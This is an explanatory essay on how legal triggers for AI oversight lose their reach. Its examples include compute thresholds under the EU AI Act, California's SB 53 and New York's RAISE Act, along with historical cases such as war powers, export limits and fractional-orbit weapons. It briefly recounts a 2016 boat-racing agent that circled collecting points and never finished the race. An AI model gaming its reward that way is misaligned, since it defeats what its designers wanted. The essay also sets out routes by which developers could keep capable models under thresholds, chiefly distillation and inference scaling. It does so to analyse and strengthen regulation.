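# How Legal Triggers for AI Oversight Lose Their Reach as Technology Changes

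## What is a legal trigger, and how can it miss what it was written for?

A legal trigger is a condition in a law that, once met, creates a duty, such as to report, test, seek approval or stop. Under many recent laws on artificial intelligence, duties begin only when a developer trains a model with a given amount of computation, releases it to the public, or lets it make a decision without a human. A company that does not meet the condition has no duties under that law, however risky its activity may be.

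Those laws are too new to show much about how triggers work over time, but older American laws offer more evidence. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to report the use of force and to end it after 60 days unless Congress authorizes it. Over the past fifty years, presidents have narrowed the conditions that start the 60-day period. Limits on computer exports are a second example. The US government set them in units of processing speed and raised them repeatedly during the 1990s.

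Lawmakers write a trigger to serve a purpose, and the purpose is often something nobody can measure directly. No instrument gives a reading of how dangerous an AI model is. So a law uses a proxy, something easy to measure that takes the place of the real concern. AI law relies on three proxies in particular:

- Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model, stands in for how capable and therefore how dangerous the model might be.
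- Release, meaning that a developer puts a model on the market or otherwise makes it available to the public, stands in for the moment when the model can start to affect people. A trigger of this sort may leave out internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own model inside the company.
- Human involvement in a decision stands in for whether anybody is exercising judgment over what the machine proposes.

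Training compute is the computation a developer uses to run huge amounts of text or other data through a model and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses each time it answers or acts. Engineers count both in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as a trigger, which is a one followed by 25 zeros; 10^26 is ten times as much, or one order of magnitude more. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 of them, while ten thousand such chips at full speed would need less than twelve days. Developers can also get a capable model without training one from scratch. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one,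 and the smaller model gains much of the ability at lower cost.

### Why lawmakers accept imperfect proxies

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) illustrates the advantage of a proxy by imagining a police officer who can ticket anyone driving faster than 55 miles per hour. She decides how fast the car was going, but not what speed is unlawful or which speeding drivers deserve to be let off. If her instructions were only to "ensure safe driving", she would have to judge every case on its circumstances. *The governance misspecification problem*, an article on how laws for new technologies go wrong, uses the same contrast between "Speed Limit 55" and "drive safely". People can follow and enforce the number far more consistently, even though some drivers are safe above 55 and others are dangerous well below it.

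Lawyers call the number a rule and the broad instruction a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content only afterwards, when somebody applies it to what they did. Leaving the content until later can make a law invalid. Montana once made it a crime to drive faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions", and the Montana Supreme Court (1998) struck down the provision as void for vagueness. The Montana Code Annotated (*61-8-303. Speed restrictions*, 2023) sets numerical limits, including 80 miles an hour on interstate highways outside the larger urban areas. But the Montana case concerned a criminal offense, and broad standards survive elsewhere. The main US antitrust statute declares illegal any contract or combination "in restraint of trade", and *The governance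 misspecification problem* counts it as a success.

A precise rule can fail to match its purpose in two ways. It is over-inclusive when it catches cases its purpose does not cover, and under-inclusive when it misses cases its purpose does cover. A minimum driving age of sixteen is both, since it keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. Schauer argues that lawmakers know this when they pick the number. On his account, a rule exists only where officials follow the generalization even in the cases it gets wrong. If they set it aside whenever it conflicted with its purpose, it would be only a rule of thumb. DeCew notes that Schauer does not regard over- and under-inclusive rules as defective. A mismatch between a rule and its purpose raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

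A trigger that covers too much tends to get noticed. In 2011 Nevada passed the first US law authorizing driverless cars, and defined an autonomous vehicle partly as one that drives itself "without the active intervention of a human operator". Commentators soon pointed out that automatic collision avoidance, already common in new cars, also takes control without the driver. *The governance misspecification problem* recounts that the legislature had to repeal the law and enact a more detailed definition, because the original came close to banning most new models.

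Under-inclusion is harder to fix than over-inclusion, and an aside in Schauer's article helps explain why. A restaurant has a sign reading "No dogs allowed". An official who admits a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, while one who uses the sign to keep out bears and pigs stretches it. Stretching looks like the bigger assertion of power, though Schauer adds that this impression depends on which official mistakes one fears more. If a trigger for oversight of a powerful technology catches a company by accident, the company will complain, and an official can excuse it without much controversy. When the trigger misses a dangerous activity, the company has no reason to complain, and an official who wants to step in may lack the authority. Courts are unlikely to close the gap. *Rules and Reversibility*, a law review article on how legal rules outlast their circumstances, observes that judges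 applying a precise rule have little incentive to ask whether current conditions still warrant it.

### Purpose, text and effect

*The governance misspecification problem* borrows its central idea from AI safety research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which were easier to program. The agent ended up driving in tight circles, repeatedly collecting the same power-ups and crashing into other boats, and never finished the course. Safety researchers describe such failures by distinguishing between the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (what they wrote down) and the revealed specification (what the system does).

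A law's purpose corresponds to the ideal specification, its text to the design specification, and its effect, as courts interpret it and officials enforce it, to the revealed specification. *The governance misspecification problem* uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where the effect fails to carry out the purpose because the law relied on a proxy that did not work. The text may fit the purpose poorly from the start, as in Nevada, or only years later, when the things it describes have changed. The effect may also differ from the text, since a trigger applies only as far as officials and courts are willing to apply it.

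This account is hard to apply because it requires knowing a rule's purpose. It uses a famous example from the philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a rule against "vehicles" in a park. The same wording is over-inclusive if the rule exists to protect visitors from diesel fumes, because it bans vehicles that give off none, and under-inclusive if the rule exists to stop loud music, because most loudspeakers are not in vehicles. Judging whether a trigger has failed therefore requires settling what it was for, and real laws often have several conflicting purposes.

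### Drift: the music player that copied from a computer

Drift occurs when technology changes and a proxy loses its link to the law's purpose, without anyone trying to avoid the law. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is a good example, although it is more complicated than it first appears.

Digital recording alarmed record companies because its copies, unlike those made on analog tape, did not get worse with each generation. Congress protected home copying but required anyone who made or imported a "digital audio recording device" to build in a system that limited copies of copies, and to pay a royalty. Legislators expected digital audio tape recorders to become common in American homes, but they never did.

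To meet the trigger, a machine had to be able to copy a "digital musical recording", defined as an object containing only sounds and material incidental to them. Objects that also held computer programs did not count, which ruled out hard drives. The exclusion probably mattered little in 1992. Judge O'Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, explained that until recently a single compact disc would have filled hundreds of floppy discs, and one song took hours to download. Then the MP3 format made music files about twelve times smaller. Diamond's Rio, a portable player, held about an hour of music and could load it only from a personal computer. Because the Rio copied from a hard drive, the appeals court found that the Act did not apply to it.

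The trial court had warned that excluding computers would "effectively eviscerate" the Act, since any recorder could escape it by passing the music through a computer. O'Scannlain replied that this might be true, but that the Act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole". A 1992 Senate report had said explicitly that the typical personal computer would fall outside the definition. He also thought the Rio fitted the Act's main purpose, which he took to be protecting personal copying. *The governance misspecification problem* takes the purpose to include blocking serial copies, and on that view the Act failed completely.

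The Senate's report supports both readings of the purpose. Drift still seems the right word for what happened to the trigger, because even a deliberate exemption can go out of date. Congress chose to leave computers out when they were a poor place to keep music, and within seven years that was no longer true.

### Design-around and reinterpretation: a weapon in a "fractional" orbit

In a design-around, someone builds a product or arranges an activity so that it falls just outside a trigger. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bound its parties "not to place in orbit around the earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". That November, the US secretary of defense announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a weapon that the Pentagon called a Fractional Orbital Bombardment System. It would enter a very low orbit, about 100 miles up, and then fire a rocket engine to drop out of it, generally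 before it had gone once around the earth. An ordinary intercontinental missile peaks at about 800 miles. The new weapon's lower path would take it under some American early-warning radars, and its point of impact would become clear only about three minutes before it struck.

When a reporter asked about the agreement on weapons in space, McNamara (1967), in *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, answered that the Soviets had agreed "not to place warheads in full orbit", so a fractional orbit did not break the agreement. The treaty does not contain the word "full". Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, objected the next day in a memo that The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* quotes. He wrote that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the altitude and speed to go all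 the way around the Earth, even if it is brought down early.

*The governance misspecification problem* describes this as Soviet planners exploiting a loophole, and treats it as settled that an object is not in orbit until it has circled the earth once. The dates make part of that account doubtful. Soviet work on the weapon began in 1962, and FAS's *R-36O / SL-X-?*, a technical history of the missile, puts the first flight test in December 1965. The treaty did not yet exist, so engineers could hardly have designed the weapon around it. Moscow did fit its legal argument to the treaty, by insisting that the system would never complete an orbit. American officials had no evidence that the tests carried nuclear warheads, so the tests probably did not violate the treaty on anyone's reading, and the real dispute was over the armed weapon.

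Nvidia's AI chips are a clearer example of designing around a legal trigger. After the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 to comply and sold the modified versions there. A year later, the Commerce Department banned those too.

Moscow's argument succeeded because Washington accepted it. The orbital case is therefore partly one of reinterpretation, in which someone reads a trigger more narrowly so that an activity no longer meets it. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit*, State Department officials argued internally that nothing in the treaty limited it to full orbits, but the administration overruled them. The essay attributes that decision largely to diplomacy, since President Johnson's administration needed Soviet help to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The other Space Review essay is more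 favorable to McNamara, arguing that the negotiators had meant only to stop countries from stationing nuclear weapons in space during peacetime. It adds that the narrow reading also protected America's own plans for nuclear-armed interceptors. Its case on intent is reasonable but relies heavily on what officials wrote after the Soviet tests had made the question urgent.

The repair came twelve years later, when the SALT II arms treaty of 1979 banned "fractional orbital missiles" by name. The treaty never entered into force, as NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* records, but the Soviet Union retired the weapon in January 1983 to comply with it.

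Reinterpretation can narrow a legal trigger without new technology or a change to the text. The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities", for example, and government lawyers have read the word narrowly enough to keep long campaigns of air strikes outside the law's 60-day limit.

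## Can a developer build a powerful model and stay under a compute threshold?

A compute threshold is a number, which leaves less room for reinterpretation than a word such as "hostilities". But someone still has to decide which computations count toward it, and Europe and the United States decide this differently. In California, a developer can probably build a model that stays under the threshold and is as capable as some of those above it, if distillation saves as much computation as the more optimistic estimates suggest. Europe's threshold is ten times lower and officials can override it, so oversight is much harder to avoid there.

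### What Europe counts

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, but the developer may try to prove otherwise.

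The rules for counting are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). These do not bind anyone, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. A developer must estimate its total before the main training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. For many large language models the estimate is simple:

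C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. A model with 250 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold. The Commission accepts a 30 percent margin of error, so a developer could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 for a model whose true figure was 1.17 × 10^25.

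Most of the computation has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then improve the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. The Commission counts the computation used in all these stages. It treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run as work on the same model, so splitting the training into stages does not lower the total. It also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model, unless that material is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts.

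The exclusions matter more to developers looking for a way around the threshold. Developers do not have to count the compute used to train a "parent" model that they distill, to train reward models (which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning), or to run experiments that only informed their engineers' work.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it changes the model significantly. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. This appears to leave a gap. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is above the 10^25 threshold, but the addition is only 31 percent of the original, so under that test neither company would have to notify anyone. The Commission calls the test "indicative" and could still decide that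 the modifier is responsible.

### How Europe corrects the number, and whether it has changed

Two procedures in the Act let officials depart from the threshold. Under one, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, using evidence such as results on benchmarks (standardized tests of ability). The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot base its argument on safety measures because, in the Commission's view, a model still poses risks that somebody must manage even after the developer has reduced them.

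The Commission can designate a model as systemic-risk even if it falls below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure adopted under powers the legislature has given it. Pressure to do so has been building for more than a year. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex, said that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local firms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's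 priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect in July, and the consolidated text of Article 51 from that month still sets the threshold at 10^25.

Whether the Commission revised its guidelines in 2026 is less clear. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The Commission issued the original version on 18 July 2025, and the thresholds the firm describes match that version. An error in the year therefore seems more likely than a revision, though it would not explain the April date.

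### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who develops one must publish a report when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

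Under SB 53, a model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not mention synthetic data, reward models or distillation. The law's duties apply to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a company that makes small changes to someone else's enormous model would seem to be exempt from them. California officials also cannot designate a model below the threshold as covered. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by January 2027 and every year after, but the legislature would have to enact them.

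The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of those at a computing cost above $5 million. Amendments in March 2026 removed the distillation clause and the $100 million minimum. As a result, falling prices can no longer take a very large model out of the law's scope, but a distilled model is covered only if its own training reaches 10^26 operations.

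| Computation | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Modifying another company's model | The modifier becomes responsible above roughly a third of the original compute | The modifier becomes responsible if it used more than 10^26 itself |
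| Inference after release | Does not count | Not mentioned |

### Better algorithms

All these thresholds depend on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computation. But a scaling law describes a given training method, and researchers keep finding better methods. If efficiency tripled each year, a model with the same abilities as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. New models with those abilities would fall outside California's law almost at once and outside the European presumption in a little over two years.

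A legislature that knew the rate of algorithmic progress could keep adjusting the threshold, and Article 51 lists "algorithmic improvements" as a reason for the Commission to do so. A 2025 essay by the research group Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind accepts that periodic updates would be enough if pre-training were only getting more efficient, but argues that the whole process of building a model has changed. When the EU drafted its Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Developers now gain much of a model's ability from other techniques, and a FLOP used for one of them can improve a model far more than a FLOP used for another.

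### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that extra training makes a model meaningfully different once it uses about 15 percent of the original training compute. They used a published scaling law in which a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls slowly as compute rises. Loss varies randomly by around 1 percent, so they took a 2 percent fall as the smallest improvement they could confidently attribute to the extra training. With their exponent of 0.15, that fall requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4 percent more, which they rounded up.

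The figure was meant to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining presented as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of the original compute, and one website alone hosts more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, far too many for a regulator to follow. European and Californian law already count a developer's own fine-tuning, so the figure is most useful for judging fine-tuning by others. The Commission's one-third test is more than twice that figure. A company could add 25 percent to the compute used for another developer's model, improve the model measurably and still fall short of the Commission's test.

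Even 15 percent is probably too high for some kinds of training. The calculation assumes that the extra compute works about as well as more pre-training would, but reinforcement learning can work much better. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch thinks that the additional training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have changed the scores very little. OpenAI has not disclosed either amount of compute or confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and o1 also used more computation for each answer. The gains of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are better documented.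 Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent with reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

The counting rules include reinforcement learning but give it too little weight. This problem may partly correct itself. In 2025, according to Epoch, developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. If reinforcement learning becomes the largest part of a model's training, its compute will push the total toward the thresholds. The models most likely to stay under the thresholds combine a modest amount of pre-training with very effective reinforcement learning.

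### Reusing an older model

Distillation separates a model's own training compute from its ability more clearly than any other technique. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed to train a new one by up to a factor of ten. They include two related reinforcement learning methods, in which a trained agent helps a new one learn. In one experiment, the new agent needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match the performance of an agent trained from scratch.

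That tenfold figure is best read as an upper estimate. Much of the evidence concerns how small a distilled model is compared with its teacher, rather than how much compute it saves at equal performance. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, the language model BERT. DistilBERT, also distilled from BERT, used 3 percent of BERT's training compute, according to Epoch, but it kept only 97 percent of BERT's performance, and both distilled models are tiny by current standards. When Pistillo and Villalobos compare distilled and ordinary models at the same performance, the best distilled ones used 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

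Model expansion has a weaker effect. A developer copies the parameters of a small trained model into part of a larger one, which then learns faster than it would from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this saved 20 to 76 percent of training compute, though most used older and much smaller models than those at issue here. The Commission counts the training behind any parameters that a new model inherits, and California counts the original run together with later modifications. A developer therefore benefits only from the compute that expansion saves, not from presenting the small model and its expansion as separate projects. A model that would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP from scratch would take 2.4 × 10^26 with a 20 percent saving, which is still above California's threshold, and 7.2 × 10^25 with a 76 percent saving, which is below it.

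When Pistillo and Villalobos were writing, neither the AI Act nor the American executive order then in force addressed distillation. They suggested covering every model whose teacher is above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The Commission's later guidelines adopted neither proposal and expressly exclude the teacher's training compute from the count.

### One distilled model under two laws

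Suppose a developer wants a model that would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train from scratch. The developer distills it from a stronger model using a tenth of that compute, 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

In California this is not a frontier model, because its training compute is less than a third of the threshold and the definition has no rule for adding the teacher's. The student has its own parameters and is not a modified copy of the teacher, though somebody could argue that the teacher's training was the "original training run". The developer's duties then depend on who trained the teacher. If the developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, it already has duties as a frontier developer, although it need not publish a release report for the student. If it used another company's model as the teacher and has trained nothing larger itself, it has no duties under the law.

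New York's original clause would have covered the student in either case, as long as the teacher was above the compute threshold and met the minimum cost for teachers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a 10^26 training run costs about $100 million. At that rate, the student would cost about $30 million, six times the clause's minimum for students.

In the EU, the student's own training compute is three times the threshold, so the student is presumed to be a systemic-risk model even if the teacher's compute is left out. If the teacher also generated private training data for the student, the compute used to generate it would raise the total further. The developer could try to rebut the presumption, but the Commission considers benchmark results as well as compute, and the student performs like a model trained with ten times as much compute.

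To get below 10^25, the developer would need to cut compute more than thirtyfold, three times the upper estimate. Even then, the Commission could designate the model. It might not need to if the developer had also trained the teacher, because an official could argue that a student distilled in-house is a later version of its teacher. The official could cite the guidelines, which mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and which take a broad view of what counts as the same model.

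The result for California depends heavily on how much compute distillation is assumed to save. With the factor of 2.5 from the direct comparison, the student would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and would remain covered. Distillation would have to reduce compute by more than a factor of three for this model to fall below the threshold.

### Letting a model think for longer

Developers can also improve a model's answers without adding to its training compute total. One way is to use more inference compute, as reasoning models such as o1 do by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before they reply. Developers can improve results further with tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which makes a model much better at programming by connecting it to other software.

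The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that longer thinking could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. He offered a rule of thumb for comparing models, in orders of magnitude:

effective compute = pre-training + 0.7 × inference

Suppose a model is trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and then given 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Those four orders of magnitude of inference compute, multiplied by 0.7, are equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model should perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP. This would be enormously expensive if every user did it for every question, but someone interested in a few important tasks would need the extra compute only for those.

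Ord's main reservation was that many techniques reach a plateau, after which more thinking stops helping. He expected the plateaus to rise quickly, and OpenAI had already shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) checked this argument against public test results. Ruiloba Portilla did the work in a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose proposal for an international agreement depends on compute thresholds. He grouped results by training compute and number of inference tokens, then averaged the best scores in each group. In every period he examined, scores leveled off as inference tokens increased. Models with more training compute also did better at any given number of inference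 tokens. On this evidence, Ord's 10^24 model would reach its plateau well before it performed like a 10^27 model.

Ruiloba Portilla concluded that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, but his own example gives a lower figure. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, the models with more training compute needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. The ratio is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. A difference of 1.4 orders would be a ratio of about 25, so perhaps somebody misread 14 as 1.4. The correction weakens the case for thresholds, because it means developers can replace training compute with less extra inference than the analysis claims.

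Either number fits an older estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson that one to two orders of magnitude of inference could replace about one of training. The figure of 1.4 is also almost exactly the inverse of Ord's 0.7, so the two authors agree on the rate at which inference can replace training. They disagree about how far a developer can continue the substitution, and the data on that question are thin. Most companies do not disclose training compute, so the analysis relies on estimates. It also leaves out repeated sampling, in which a model answers the same question many times and the developer keeps the best answer. In one coding experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, a thousandfold increase in sampling had the same effect as increasing training compute by more than two orders of magnitude.

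The substitution works better for some tasks than for others. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with about nine times the compute of the other. On a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from each additional token as the smaller one. On a benchmark of conversations that require tool use, the smaller model gained more. Harder tasks generally favored the larger model, which is mildly reassuring if dangerous tasks are also hard.

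Cost may deter some developers, since, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out, a model that needs far more computation for every answer is expensive to offer to the public. But the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year, by Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate. At that rate, falling costs would offset a 25-fold premium for extra inference in nine months. His estimates vary widely with the method, and one is only 27-fold a year, but even that would offset the premium within a year.

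Pistillo and Villalobos recommend converting unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. In the best reply to this idea, an essay published by Forethought, Ord argues that a training threshold regulates dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would regulate dangerous uses, and the same model could be above it for one customer and below it for the next. This objection seems decisive for a law like the EU's, which requires developers to estimate their total before training starts, when they cannot know how much inference compute their customers will use.

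### Training on a model's own best answers

A more serious problem arises when developers use inference inside the training process. Ord describes a method called iterated distillation and amplification, which DeepMind used in 2017 for its Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero. The company started with a model that judged positions quickly, without searching ahead. It "amplified" the model by using it to guide a search through thousands of possible continuations, which produced stronger moves but took much more computation per move. It then trained the model to predict the results of that search without running it. DeepMind repeated this cycle, using each improved model to guide a new search that produced still better moves.

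Within 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the model played at roughly the level of a human professional even without search.

A language model could in principle improve in the same way. It would reason at length about many problems, its developer would keep the best solutions, and a new model would learn to produce such solutions directly. The developer would need the extra inference only during training, and customers would get the benefit without paying for longer answers. Ord adds that this might stall early or take years of engineering. Many of the tasks people give to language models have no measure of success as clear as winning a game of Go.

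Ruiloba Portilla found this possibility harder to dismiss than Ord's argument about inference after release, although his evidence is indirect. Developers increasingly choose smaller models and train them on more data than would be optimal if training compute were the only concern. Relative to that optimum, the number of parameters has been shrinking by a factor of about 0.58 a year. Small models are cheap to run, which is useful for generating a lot of synthetic data but equally useful for serving millions of customers. The trend therefore shows that the method is becoming affordable, but not that anyone is using it on a large scale.

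European law should count at least some of this, because the Commission includes private synthetic data. Epoch AI puts the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 at about a quarter of the model's pre-training compute budget, which it describes as an extreme case. But the exclusion for parent models creates a difficulty when the cycle repeats. If a developer distills each round into a new model instead of continuing to train the same one, only the latest model's training and data count toward the total. A developer could go through ten generations without any of them reaching 10^25. The Commission's best answer is probably its broad view of what counts as the same model, but no court has yet ruled on how far that view extends.

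SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. A Californian developer could argue that generating it is not part of a "training run", and an official would find little in the definition to rebut that argument.

### Too many models above the line

Thresholds also become over-inclusive as computing gets cheaper. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and knew of none above 10^26. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably exceed the European threshold of 10^25 within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, projected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. If these projections are right, California's threshold of 10^26 will cover more models at the end of 2028 than Europe's did at the end of 2024.

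Whether this is a fault depends on what the threshold is for. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover many models that no longer belong in that group. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a much steadier number, about 14 to 16 new models a year. The European threshold should therefore rise if its purpose is to cover only the most advanced models. If the concern is a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, a model remains just as dangerous when better ones exist. Algorithmic progress also lets developers reach the same ability with less computation, so in that case the threshold should fall.

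Public pressure in Europe has been to raise the compute threshold, which is to be expected because companies complain only about triggers that catch too much. But Bertuzzi reports that independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also favored revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut it, so the case for change is not only commercial.

Despite these weaknesses, even the critics want to keep compute thresholds. Developers allocate most of their computation before training begins, which gives a regulator early warning. Auditors can check the figure afterwards, and it is roughly comparable across companies. Tests of a finished model come too late to give that warning, and their results are harder to compare. Epoch AI also expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on computation. It suggests using compute only to identify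 which models deserve a closer look, and combining it with direct evaluations. Ruiloba Portilla reaches a similar conclusion because he finds that training compute still limits how much a model can gain from inference.

The argument for using a compute threshold as a first filter is convincing only if the law has a way to correct the filter's mistakes. In the EU, the Commission can designate capable models below the threshold, and developers can rebut the presumption for models above it. California has neither mechanism. Its revenue test spares smaller companies some of the duties, but it cannot bring in a capable model below 10^26 FLOP. Raising the European threshold to 10^26 would relieve many developers of unremarkable models, but it would also put the distilled model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP outside the presumption, so the Commission would have to notice that model and designate it.

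## What happened to earlier limits set in computing power?

Thresholds for training compute are only a few years old, but the United States has restricted exports based on computing power since the early 1990s, first for supercomputers and then, from October 2022, for AI chips. Officials kept raising the supercomputer limit long after they knew that the measure behind it had stopped working. They replaced the measure for chips within a year, but Nvidia sold redesigned chips in China for most of that time.

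### The supercomputer limit

American officials feared that foreign governments would use powerful computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons, so exporters needed a license for machines above a certain speed. The Commerce Department rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated the rating from a machine's specifications with a fixed formula and did not have to time the machine on real work. The rating depended mostly on the processor's clock speed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, pointed out that the rating left out how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors.

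The first limit was 195 MTOPS. *The governance misspecification problem* dates it to 1991, but McLoughlin and Fergusson's report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), gives 1992. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, from close allies, which needed no license, to states such as Iran and North Korea, which could buy almost nothing. Most later debate was about tier 3, a group of about fifty countries that included China, Russia and India. The figures from 1996 onward are the limits for civilian buyers in those countries.

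| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 or 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The 85,000 limit took effect on January 19, 2001, under the Bureau of Export Administration's rule *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), though some accounts date it to 2000.

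Between 1991 and 2002 the limit rose by a factor of 974, or about 87 percent a year (974^(1/11) ≈ 1.87), doubling every 13 months. The rate is rough because the early figures did not apply to the same group of buyers as the later ones. The computing power that a dollar buys has historically doubled about every two years, and at that pace the limit would have risen by a factor of only 45. The limit rose faster partly because manufacturers were putting more processors into each machine as well as faster ones. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the 190,000 limit matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

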